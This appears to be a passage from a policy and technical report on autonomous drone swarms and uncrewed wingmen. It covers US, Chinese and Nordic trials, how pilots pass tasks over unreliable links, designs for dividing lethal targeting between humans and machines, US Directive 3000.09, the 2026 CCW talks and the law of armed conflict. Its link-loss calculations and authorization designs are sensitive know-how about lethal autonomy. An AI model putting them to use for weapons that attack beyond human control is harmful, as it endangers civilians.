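American work on dividing tasks without a reliable link began long before these tests. In 2018, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested up to six real aircraft together with 24 simulated ones in Arizona under its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program. A human commander gave the aircraft objectives, and they divided the work among themselves and carried out mock attacks on both planned targets and ones that appeared during the mission. DARPA reported that the aircraft could continue without live human direction when communications failed.

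CODE is therefore closer to decentralized target assignment than anything in the public accounts from Ukraine. But the attacks were simulated, and the favourable report came from the agency that funded the work.

A second DARPA program, OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), aimed to develop swarms of up to 250 small air and ground robots for use in cities. Operators chose a tactic, such as surrounding a building, instead of steering each robot. After the final field experiment in 2021, the contractor Raytheon reported that one person had controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. The experiment tested supervision of many machines at once and didn't involve live attacks.

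The Pentagon's current competition, Swarm Forge, includes 27 companies. A defence official told Bloomberg that people in its trials are "on the loop", meaning that drones may find and attack a target autonomously but a human commander confirms the choice. If the drones must wait for that confirmation, the commander is *in* the loop by the usual definition.

The confirmation mattered in the June 2026 trial, where commanders refused some drones' proposals to attack white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and the official suspected that their recognition software had fallen back on earlier training with white Toyota pickups in a desert. A hard constraint on location should have ruled out the pickups before any proposal reached a commander, however much they resembled military vehicles, so either the drones had no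 such constraint or it failed.

Another program, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, is meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The Pentagon launched it as a competition in January 2026 and announced progress on 19 November. As reported in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the announcement covers how operators "task, manage and understand" the vehicles but not who picks targets or where the software computes the assignments. The Pentagon says it will publish the results when the competition ends.

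A new military command may eventually use such software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A temporary team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's approved mission is mainly to build and supply uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply, and it leaves open how much the drones will decide for themselves.

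### Chinese trials and northern European swarms

Several Chinese trials show that large groups can launch and fly together. In 2017, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones in formation. A 2020 video from one of its institutes showed drones launching from tubes on a truck and from a helicopter. In 2022, researchers at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest, with each drone computing its own path. These trials don't show who would choose targets in an attack or match drones to them.

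Sweden and Norway have moved towards regular military use. Jennings's *Sweden to field fast-tracked 'swarming drone' capability, says defence minister* describes a Saab system that lets one soldier control up to 100 small drones for reconnaissance and other tasks. *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, by the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, reports the delivery to Norway's army. FFI first flew its Valkyrie swarm in 2020, and military personnel tested it in a winter exercise in 2024. Fielding a swarm therefore does not show that it assigns lethal targets.

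### The answers side by side

"Not public" marks an answer that the accounts above don't give.

| System and setting | Kind of target | Individual target | Matching of drones to targets | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auterion in Maryland, demonstration with chalk | Operator | Operator | Not public | Operator |
| Auterion in Florida, live-fire test | Operator | Operator | Not public | Operator authorized the strikes |
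| Swarmer in Ukraine, combat | Not public | Operator confirms | Software helps, method not public | Operator permits the attack, drones may settle order and timing |
| Ukrainian drones with target lock, combat | Operator | Operator | None, one drone | Operator starts the attack, drone finishes it |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut, combat test by the maker's account | Instruction to attack everything | Drones | Not public | Drones |
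| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, combat by Ukraine's account | Not public | Drone | None, one drone | Not public |
| Scaleout in Sweden, trial | People, through mission settings | Drone | None, one drone | Drone, after people started the mission |
| Swarm Forge, June 2026 trial | People | Drones propose, commanders confirm | Not public | Not public |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, in development | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
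| Chinese swarm trials | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### Does any fielded swarm bid for lethal targets?

None of these accounts describes a fielded swarm whose drones exchange bids for lethal targets. Swarmer's software may do something similar, but the public descriptions fit a central computer or a fixed order of attack equally well. The lack of such a description is only weak evidence that no such swarm exists, because armies and companies have good reasons to keep their methods secret.

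The small size of the swarms is another reason for doubt. Auterion used three drones in Florida, five in Maryland and ten in Munich, and Meier told Resilience Media that the company had shown swarms of 22 with the US Marine Corps. Groups this small don't need an auction to save computing time, so jamming is a better reason to use one. A swarm that loses its link to the command centre would have to reassign targets itself or keep its existing pairings, as the target locks common in Ukraine do.

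Five drones hitting five points look the same on video whether an operator, a central computer or an auction assigned the targets. Message logs could show which one did. Evaluators could also test whether the drones decide for themselves by giving them survey sites, cutting the link to the ground station, removing one drone and watching whether another takes over its site. They would still need the logs to tell whether the drones had exchanged bids or had each computed the same plan from shared data.

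## How does a crewed aircraft pass tasks to uncrewed wingmen over a limited link?

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed aircraft built to fly missions with a crewed fighter and take tasks from its pilot. The pilot can't steer a second aircraft while flying the fighter, so he or she sends short task-level commands, such as "patrol this area". The wingman's software works out how to fly the task and reports back. This is a small case of hierarchical control, with the pilot at the top.

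The commands vary in how much they leave to the software. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a trial in which the pilot of an F-22 fighter changed the waypoints of an MQ-20, a General Atomics combat drone, had it fly patrols and gave it simulated threats to engage. A waypoint sets where the drone goes. A patrol order lets it choose its path within an area, and an order to engage can also let it choose its position and timing.

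Sending a wingman tasks requires far less of the radio link than steering it remotely. Twenty steering corrections a second add up to 12,000 messages in ten minutes, and a late correction is useless. Over the same ten minutes, one order, one reply and a status report every ten seconds add up to 62 messages, most of which can arrive a few seconds late without harm. But if the pilot needs live video to make a decision, the link still has to carry it.

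### One task from request to fallback

Suppose a pilot watching a wildfire wants one of four uncrewed aircraft to map the fire's northern edge. The simplified sequence below does not follow any particular aircraft's message format.

| Step | What must cross the link |
|---|---|
| Before the request | Each wingman's position, remaining fuel and working sensors |
| Request | Task number, area, height limits, deadline and what to do if the link fails |
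| Acceptance | Task number and yes or no, with an arrival time or a reason for refusing |
| Execution | Progress reports from the wingman, changes or a cancellation from the pilot |
| Loss of link | Nothing, so each side relies on what it has stored |
| Fallback | Nothing until contact returns, then a report of what the wingman did |

The wingman should check the order against its fuel and any forbidden areas before accepting it. It then plans its own route, so the pilot doesn't have to send one or approve every turn.

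If the link randomly loses a quarter of orders and replies, and the pilot's system sends an order up to three times, there is an 8 percent chance that it receives no reply. In about four out of five of those cases, the wingman has received the order anyway. Every repeat therefore needs the same task number as the original, or the wingman could treat it as a new task.

A wingman also needs a rule for deciding that it has lost the link. If the fighter sends a check-in signal every ten seconds, the wingman could start its fallback after missing three in a row. But if 25 percent of signals are lost at random, three misses in a row would occur in about half of all ten-minute flights. Waiting for six misses in a row cuts the chance to about 1 percent, but then the wingman takes a minute to detect a real break.

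If the wingman loses the link while mapping the fire, it could reasonably finish the map and deliver it later, circle at an agreed place, or fly home. The pilot needs to know which it will do, because otherwise a second aircraft may go to map an edge that the first is already mapping.

An end time in the original order can keep two aircraft from working on the same task without further messages. If the wingman must stop at 14:20 and the pilot waits until 14:21 to reassign the task, their work won't overlap as long as the pilot's and wingman's clocks agree to within a minute. MURDOCH's time-limited contracts worked on the same principle. An end time also limits how long a wingman can continue a task that the pilot has tried to cancel.

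### The American aircraft and their software

The US Air Force has two Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) designs in production, General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026), the prototypes, designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025, and both companies won production contracts in June 2026.

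The Air Force plans to buy at least 150 uncrewed wingmen by the end of the decade. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports a goal of 500 by 2032 and an eventual fleet of 1,000. An Air Force official said in June that the drones had met the goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A fighter, which implies about $28 million each (Breaking Defense, *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). The YFQ-42A was grounded for a month after one crashed in the California desert during testing.

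The Air Force buys mission software for its uncrewed wingmen separately from the aircraft. Six companies hold contracts for the software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also have funding for the first of two six-month competitive phases. The Air Force hasn't yet decided which company's software will usually interpret a pilot's orders, but it intends to pick a primary supplier by summer 2027.

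The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard for connecting mission software to aircraft, makes this competition possible. The Air Force published it in July 2026. Smith (2026) explains in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* that the standard separates mission software from the systems that keep the aircraft flying safely. A company can then update how a drone patrols without affecting its airworthiness. The standard's public page, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, lists a flight during which a YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's.

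If that switch happens during a task, the second program needs any area limit and end time the pilot gave the first. It also needs a record of any cancellation. One solution would be to store such limits outside the replaceable software, where every supplier's program would have to obey them.

A related standard, the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), gives different machines common definitions for commands and reports on the situation. Open Arsenal's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)* notes that open architectures for autonomy draw on it. Version 2.5 came out in January 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026), UCI doesn't prescribe how messages travel, so two aircraft can share a definition of an order and still have no reliable way to deliver it. Whoever builds the rest of the system must still provide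 ways to resend lost messages and decide when a link has failed.

### Fighter pilots take control

An F-22 pilot first controlled an MQ-20 in flight on 21 October 2025, over Nevada. The pilot used a tablet, as reported in Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). MOAA's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* describes a later pairing, announced in May 2026, in which satellites in low Earth orbit linked an F-35 and an MQ-20. A satellite link lets the two aircraft fly farther apart than a direct radio link would, but it also makes the pilot depend on the satellites.

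The two CCA designs followed more slowly. General Atomics says a YFQ-42A carried out commands from a ground operator for more than four hours in February 2026. Crewed fighters flew alongside both designs that summer but didn't control them. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A in early October. The drone's software turned high-level orders into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

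The Air Force will pair its CCAs with the F-22 first and is considering other fighters. Orders may also come from the ground. In August 2026, the Air Force brought five companies to Ohio to test prototypes of a command post for CCAs that crews can set up quickly in the field (U.S. Air Force, 2026). A second source of orders helps if the fighter's link fails, as long as the wingman has a rule for whose orders to follow.

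Handing a wingman from one controller to another runs into the Two Generals problem. If the handover messages get lost, both controllers may believe they are in charge, or neither may. A simple default is for the wingman to follow its old controller until it receives a valid handover, and then ignore that controller's orders. This can leave the wingman waiting for orders from a controller who has stopped sending them, but it prevents the wingman from following two controllers at once.

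### Missile tests

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A became the first of the Air Force's CCAs to fire a live missile, launching an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target. Anduril told Breaking Defense that its software received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired.

A target track is a running estimate of where an object is and how it is moving. Anduril's short account omits the track's source and its age when the operator gave the order. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 km in ten seconds, so an operator on a slow link may approve an attack based on an outdated track.

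In November, the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, also at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, quotes an Air Force statement that earlier flights with inert weapons had checked whether the platform executed operator commands "precisely". That check doesn't cover commands that fail to arrive.

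In December 2025, Australia's air force used a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat to hit a real target drone with an AIM-120, according to Breaking Defense. Rogoway reports that Turkey has carried out a similar test with its own drone. These firings show that an uncrewed aircraft can carry and launch the missile, but they provide little evidence of how a pilot would divide several targets among several wingmen.

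### How many wingmen can one pilot direct?

The flights with fighter pilots show that the connection works, but they don't show how many drones a pilot can supervise, because each paired one pilot with one drone. Raytheon reported that one person supervised 130 real drones in the OFFSET experiment, but that person wasn't also flying a fighter, so the number isn't a good guide to what a pilot could manage.

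A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. If each wingman needs t seconds of the pilot's attention every T seconds, and flying the fighter takes up a share f of that attention, the pilot can direct at most

**N = (1 − f) × T ÷ t wingmen**

If each wingman needs ten seconds of attention every two minutes, a person with nothing else to do could direct twelve. If flying the fighter takes three quarters of the pilot's attention, the number falls to three. These figures are invented, but they show why the number of wingmen a person can direct from a desk on the ground may not carry over to a cockpit.

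The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that wingmen need attention one at a time. If four wingmen each need ten seconds of the pilot's attention every two minutes, at random times, a given request has a 23 percent chance of arriving while the pilot is still dealing with another. Combat probably makes this worse, because an event that requires a decision for one wingman, such as a new threat or a burst of jamming, is likely to affect the others too.

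A proper workload study would have the same pilots fly comparable missions with one, two and four wingmen, in varying order. It would record how long they took to answer requests, what they missed and how hard they found the work. It should also cut the link without warning in some runs, since sorting out afterwards which wingman has which task may take more attention than assigning the tasks. For attacks, it matters more that pilots spot wrong target suggestions than that they approve suggestions in time.

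Better software reduces t, but it can do so by taking decisions away from the pilot. If a preset rule determines whether a wingman investigates an unknown vehicle, the pilot can direct more aircraft but decides less about each one. A claim that one pilot can manage eight wingmen is therefore of little use unless it specifies which decisions no longer go to the pilot.

### Giving tasks and bidding for them

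When a pilot is in charge, a named person assigns each task, so no drone can win one with a false bid or an outdated score. The drawback is that someone has to notice when a wingman drops out and reassign its task. Drones that bid among themselves can do this even when the pilot is out of reach.

The two can also work together. In the wildfire example, the pilot could order the four wingmen as a group to map the whole fire and let them bid for its four sides. The group order needs to reach only one wingman that can relay it, which happens more than 99 percent of the time when 25 percent of messages are lost, whereas four separate orders must all arrive. The wingmen must then exchange bids, but they may be much closer to each other than to the pilot.

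Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack* describes a similar division of labour in Swarmer's system, where people rank the targets and different drones do different tasks. The CCA flights with fighter pilots don't show whether the American wingmen will divide work this way, because each flight included only one wingman.

Combining direct orders with an auction creates another way for two wingmen to take the same task. If the pilot orders one wingman to map the north side while the group is still bidding, another that hasn't heard about the order may win that task in the auction. Direct orders would have to outrank every bid, and each drone would have to pass them on along with its winner table. Even then, a drone that is out of contact could fly to the north side because it had won that task earlier.

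For attacks, "the pilot gave the task" can mean that the pilot matched one wingman to one target, approved a list of targets for the group to divide, or approved only an area and let the wingmen choose the targets.

### Who releases the weapon?

The U.S. Air Force rules out autonomous use of weapons by CCAs. According to its statement on the July test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times.

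In the same statement, General Dale White says the tests support the view that CCAs "can execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two claims are compatible if the pilot makes the decision and the software carries out the steps. How much the pilot has decided depends on the parameters, which could specify one tracked aircraft for the next thirty seconds, or any aircraft of a certain type in a large area for the next twenty minutes.

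The effect of a broken link depends on when it breaks. If the link fails before the attack order arrives, the wingman has no permission to attack. Once the missile has left, the wingman can no longer hold it back. If the link fails after the wingman receives the order but before it fires, the pilot may have just seen a reason to stop the attack but can't tell the wingman.

The July statement doesn't explain what a CCA does if it loses the link after receiving an attack order. If the pilot must send a separate release command immediately before launch, losing the link stops the attack. If the original order is enough, the CCA could attack while out of contact, unless its lost-link instructions forbid it. Anduril's description of an operator who "tasked the aircraft to engage the target" fits either arrangement.

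Taken literally, a promise of human command "at all times" would require the wingman to hold its fire whenever the link is down, because no one can command an aircraft that can't receive orders. The Air Force may well have such a rule, and it would have an obvious reason to keep it secret, since an opponent who knew of it could stop an attack by jamming the link. The Air Force chief of staff, General Ken Wilsbach, declined to give Breaking Defense more details of the July test, citing operational security.

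The strongest military argument against the rule is that a wingman that can't fire without a link is least useful where jamming is heaviest, which is where the Air Force most wants to send uncrewed aircraft. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) reports that Shield AI already advertises software that can complete missions without direct human intervention. This ability has few drawbacks for reconnaissance. In an attack, it is compatible with the Air Force's promise only if the software may not fire a weapon on its own, or if an order given before the link failed still counts as the human decision.

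Testers could answer the technical part of this question with another digital target. They would give a wingman an attack task, cut the link before launch, cancel the task from the fighter and record whether the wingman still fires.

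## Which human choices survive once the swarm assigns targets?

Armed drones that divide tasks among themselves may decide only which drone attacks each target, or they may also decide which targets to attack. In the first case, a commander can still choose every target personally.

If a commander has approved five targets and sends five drones, one to each, the swarm can pair them in

**5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways**

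All 120 pairings strike the same five targets. If the swarm may instead pick any five of twenty candidates, it can strike

**20! ÷ (5! × 15!) = 15,504 different sets of targets**

The number of possible target sets doesn't show how much the choice among them matters. Twenty tanks in an empty field may be nearly interchangeable. But if one is parked beside a clinic, a quarter of the possible sets include it, and the swarm's scoring formula determines whether that tank is selected.

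Which drone goes to which target can also matter. If one of the five drones carries a heavier warhead and one approved target stands near houses, 24 of the 120 pairings send the heavier warhead there. A hard constraint can rule out those 24 and let the swarm choose among the other 96.

When drones can't exchange messages, how they divide up the targets can also determine which targets are attacked. If five drones each pick independently from five approved targets, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 outcomes, and only 120 of them cover every target. In the rest, the drones strike at least one target more than once and miss at least one other. If a drone crashes, the choices of the remaining four determine which target escapes attack. A commander who wants to control what the swarm attacks therefore has to do more than approve the targets, and must also set their order of priority and how many drones may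 strike each one.

### Four ways to divide the decision

The designs below are ordered by how much they leave to the swarm, from least to most. However, a list drawn up hours before a strike can be a weaker control than an approval given seconds before it.

| Design | What the human knows when deciding | What the swarm can still change | If contact fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of targets | Each target's identity, and its surroundings when the human made the list | Pairing, order and timing, and which targets to skip if drones run short | The drones can continue until the entries on the list expire |
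| Approval of each proposed assignment | One proposed target at a time, perhaps with a recent image | Which candidates to propose, and in what order | The drones stop, except for attacks a human has already approved |
| Veto within a time limit | The same, if the human looks in time | Which candidates to propose, and every attack that nobody vetoes | The drones continue if silence counts as consent |
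| Permission bounded by area, time and target type | What is likely to be in the area, but not the individual targets | Everything within the bounds | The drones continue until the permission expires |

A fixed list works best for targets that don't move. If the list includes a vehicle, a drone must find and recognize it again, and if it picks the wrong one, it replaces the human's choice with a different target. The list also can't show that a repair crew arrived at a radar station after the list was made.

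Requiring approval lets the human decide with more recent information, but the swarm selects which proposals the human sees. An operator shown five of twenty candidates can refuse any of the five but may never learn about the other fifteen. Designers must also decide whether an approval covers a target or only one drone's attack on it. If it covers the target, another drone can take over after a crash without new approval. If it covers only one drone's attack, every reassignment needs a new approval, which may not get through.

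A veto makes the link much more important, because a lost message counts as consent. The supervisor can stop an attack only if the proposal reaches them and their veto reaches the drone. If each message is sent once and has a 25 percent chance of being lost, both arrive 56 percent of the time, so 44 percent of the attacks that the supervisor would have vetoed go ahead. Sending each message up to three times cuts this to about 3 percent if losses are independent. Under the approval design, the same losses would delay or prevent attacks.

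Designers can reduce this risk by making a drone hold its fire unless it has confirmed that the supervisor's screen showed the proposal and that the link still works when the countdown ends. These checks don't prove that the supervisor reviewed the proposal. If five proposals arrive together with a 20-second limit and the supervisor needs eight seconds for each, three will go ahead before the supervisor has finished checking them.

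With bounded permission, the human approves a target description, and the drones may attack anything that their software classifies as matching it. The choice of targets depends less on the software when the area is small and people have just searched it than when it is large and they last saw it yesterday. The permission also needs a maximum number of attacks, which the drones must divide among themselves beforehand in case the swarm splits.

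### When should an authorization expire?

An expiry time limits how long drones can act on a decision that nobody can update. The right length depends on how fast the situation changes. If civilians enter an area at random, at an average of λ arrivals per hour, the chance of at least one arrival in T hours is

**1 − e^(−λT)**

With one arrival every two hours on average, λ is 0.5 per hour, and the chance of at least one arrival is 8 percent over ten minutes and 39 percent over an hour. Keeping that chance below 5 percent would require the authorization to expire after about six minutes. Real arrivals are less regular. A market opening or a shift change can fill an area all at once, so a commander who knows that one is coming should end the authorization before it happens.

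Short authorizations need frequent renewal. If a commander sends a renewal every two minutes and each lasts six minutes, a drone loses its permission after missing three in a row. If 25 percent of renewals are lost at random, a drone has a 1.6 percent chance of missing any given three in a row. With ten drones on independent links, the chance that at least one misses all three is 15 percent. In return, a drone that has lost contact can act on a withdrawn authorization for at most six minutes after the commander sent the last renewal it received.

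As with Horaira's expiring claims, drones that relay a renewal must keep its original expiry time. If each drone reset the expiry time when it received a copy, the drones could extend the authorization indefinitely by passing copies back and forth.

A drone should also compare the expiry time with the time it would strike, not the time it sets out. Expiry need not end its mission, because the drone can still observe and report.

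### What supervisors can see and do

Approvals and vetoes help only if the person giving them understands the situation. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, reviewed research on how people operate swarms and found that operators often struggle to tell what state a swarm is in or how it will respond to a command.

Each added drone can interact with all the others, so five drones form 10 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. Too much work makes operators lose track of the swarm, and too little can do the same, because people who mostly watch get bored and stop paying attention. If an emergency then requires closer control, they need time to work out what is happening.

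Operators also tend to judge a swarm by how it looks, which isn't always a good guide to how well it is performing. Verbruggen notes that when drones coordinate by consensus, people can't readily see the agreement forming. Ten drones circling over a valley look the same whether their winner tables match or half of them are about to fly to the same place.

An operator sometimes does best to send no command, because a swarm may need time to settle before it can respond well to another order. Researchers call this "neglect benevolence". For example, repeated orders to regroup can further break up a swarm that has already partly split. An unreliable link makes it harder to decide whether to wait, since an operator who sees no response can't tell whether the order got lost or the drones are still carrying it out.

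The final field experiment in DARPA's OFFSET program tested supervision on a large scale. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and two colleagues estimated the workload of the person commanding the Raytheon team's swarm. The estimates often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. This is good evidence that one person can direct about 100 robots through a mission. The study didn't set out to measure whether that person would notice a wrong target, so it is much weaker evidence on that point.

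People may also rely too heavily on a machine's proposals. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, participants carried out a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring. Approving targets creates a similar temptation to defer to the machine, although the experiment didn't involve a swarm or a weapon.

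If 5 percent of a swarm's proposals are wrong and an operator approves twenty without checking, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 64 percent. An operator who catches half of the errors reduces that chance to 40 percent. Testers could measure how many errors operators catch by inserting wrong proposals into a simulation, varying the time limit and the number of drones. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020 that there was a "dearth of studies" on how people can effectively command swarms.

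### Is it enough to command the swarm as a whole?

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that directly controlling each robot in a swarm is impossible and counterproductive, so human involvement must shift to the swarm as a whole. They distinguish the orders people give, how those orders reach the robots, and how the robots coordinate to carry them out. They think robots can interact with each other without escaping human control. For example, a commander who has approved five targets has little need to follow the auction that selects one of the 120 ways to pair robots with those targets.

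Verbruggen is more doubtful because nobody can command a swarm as such. Only the individual drones exist physically, and the group's behaviour results from how they respond to their orders, their surroundings and one another. Operators can switch between preprogrammed behaviours, adjust settings, steer selected drones or place virtual markers that attract or repel the others, but many of these methods work indirectly. Testing each drone separately doesn't show how they will behave together, though she accepts that researchers may solve this problem.

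Her objection is strongest for emergent coordination, which she also considers the most worrying case. An auction over a fixed list is easier to contain because each drone can reject any target that isn't on the list, even though the auction's result may be hard to predict. A bounded permission provides no such list, so unpredictable coordination can change what the swarm attacks. Commanding "the swarm as a whole" doesn't prevent this, because the order could be either "attack these five vehicles" or "attack any military vehicle in this valley."

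According to the report by Bruun and colleagues, the United States and the United Kingdom hold that people can exercise enough judgment by setting bounds in advance. Verbruggen's evidence can also support this view. If supervisors are overloaded and have only seconds to decide, a limit that a commander and a lawyer worked out beforehand may involve more judgment than a hurried veto, and it still applies when the link fails.

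Verbruggen's comparison of two air-defence systems suggests that limits set in advance express a commander's judgment only if the commander can fit them to the mission. For the naval system Aegis, commanders write a set of rules for each mission, and a person has to insert a physical key before the system can fire a missile. Operators of the land-based Patriot choose from preprogrammed modes. In Verbruggen's view, Aegis therefore reflects the mission commander's intentions, while Patriot reflects those of its designers and testers. She has the same concern about ready-made "playbooks" of swarm tactics.

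The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants limits set in advance, but doesn't consider them sufficient. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, together with human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

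This last requirement is the main difference from the view that bounds are enough. Like the US Air Force's promise of human command at all times, it would require drones to hold their fire whenever the link failed. Defenders of advance bounds can object that this would give the enemy a reason to jam the link. The ICRC's side can reply that an old judgment is still out of date when the cause is jamming. A short expiry time narrows the disagreement without resolving it, because the drones would still be attacking for a few minutes with no one able to stop them.

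### What US policy requires

The current US policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The first version used the same phrase (Department of Defense, 2012). Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the update for missing a chance to clarify the earlier text.

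The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The weapon may still prioritize the selected targets and time its shots. A swarm fits this definition if it divides an operator-approved target list among its drones or waits for an operator to approve each target.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This includes supervised weapons whose attacks an operator can veto. A swarm is also autonomous if the operator only approves a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, because a type doesn't count as a specific group of targets selected by the operator.

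A particular formation of enemy tanks does count as a group that an operator can select, however. An operator could apparently select a formation of twenty tanks, let five drones choose which five to attack from the 15,504 possible sets, and still be using a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive therefore distinguishes targets that a person has selected, individually or as a group, from targets that nobody has selected. It treats a swarm that chooses targets within a selected group the same as one that only decides which drone attacks which target.

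The classification matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

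The directive's most relevant rule for lost contact is that a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A drone without a link can't get that input, so it must stop when its time runs out. But the directive has no general rule that a drone must stop as soon as the link fails.

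The 2012 version had a narrower rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets after losing communications. The 2023 text omits this rule, but a weapon intended to select its own targets after losing contact wouldn't count as semi-autonomous, so it would normally need the senior review and could still be approved.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), "appropriate levels of human judgment" still lacks a clear definition. Congress may add to these requirements. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law. The bill would also require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.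 If the bill becomes law in this form, officials will have to work out how a swarm that is expected to lose contact can meet the intervention requirement.

### The UN talks in November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, its members met in Geneva for a review conference, where many hoped to start negotiating binding rules. Midway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported such rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

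The conference ended with much less. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 member states couldn't agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Agence France-Presse's more positive report, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), describes an agreement on 21 November to open a path towards international regulation, but notes that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant to accept a binding treaty. CCW decisions require consensus, so a few states can block what most others want.

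The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". On 24 November its president argued for human control at the UN Security Council. The Geneva conference set no binding standard for how much control a person must have over an attack, or for what a weapon must do when it loses contact. Existing international humanitarian law still applies, but each state decides which of the four designs, if any, gives people enough control.

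## Who decides on an attack in law when many machines share the decision?

The main treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, which covers international armed conflicts. Negotiators wrote them with human attackers in mind. Article 49 defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When drones divide targets among themselves, it isn't obvious what counts as one attack or who decided on it.

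The duties give effect to three principles of IHL.

- *Distinction* means telling military targets apart from civilians and civilian objects, and directing attacks only at the military ones.
- *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- *Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

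Countries outside the treaty, including the United States, have similar duties under customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. But as Bruun and colleagues note, the customary rule on precautions uses the passive voice, so it doesn't name the people who must take them. The treaty does name them. One legal expert at their workshop said that "the law does not bite on machines", and many of the experts there saw the treaty's wording as a reason why states can't leave these duties entirely to machines.

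### One attack or ten?

Suppose a commander releases ten drones over a valley at 06:00 and authorizes them to attack rocket launchers there until 07:00. A reconnaissance flight an hour earlier found launchers and no civilian traffic. At 06:15 the drones lose contact with their operator but can still exchange bids and reassign targets among themselves. At 06:20 a civilian truck carrying drainage pipes enters the valley. Drone 3 detects it first and classifies it as a launcher, but drone 7 is closer and wins the task. At 06:25 drone 7 destroys the truck and kills the driver. The other nine drones hit real launchers.

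The treaty doesn't specify how to count these strikes. Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute gives the example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon twice in one day. At noon it fires seven shots at four tanks, and at 15:00 it fires six shots at four tanks. The commander has launched two attacks if each activation counts, eight if each tank counts and thirteen if each shot counts.

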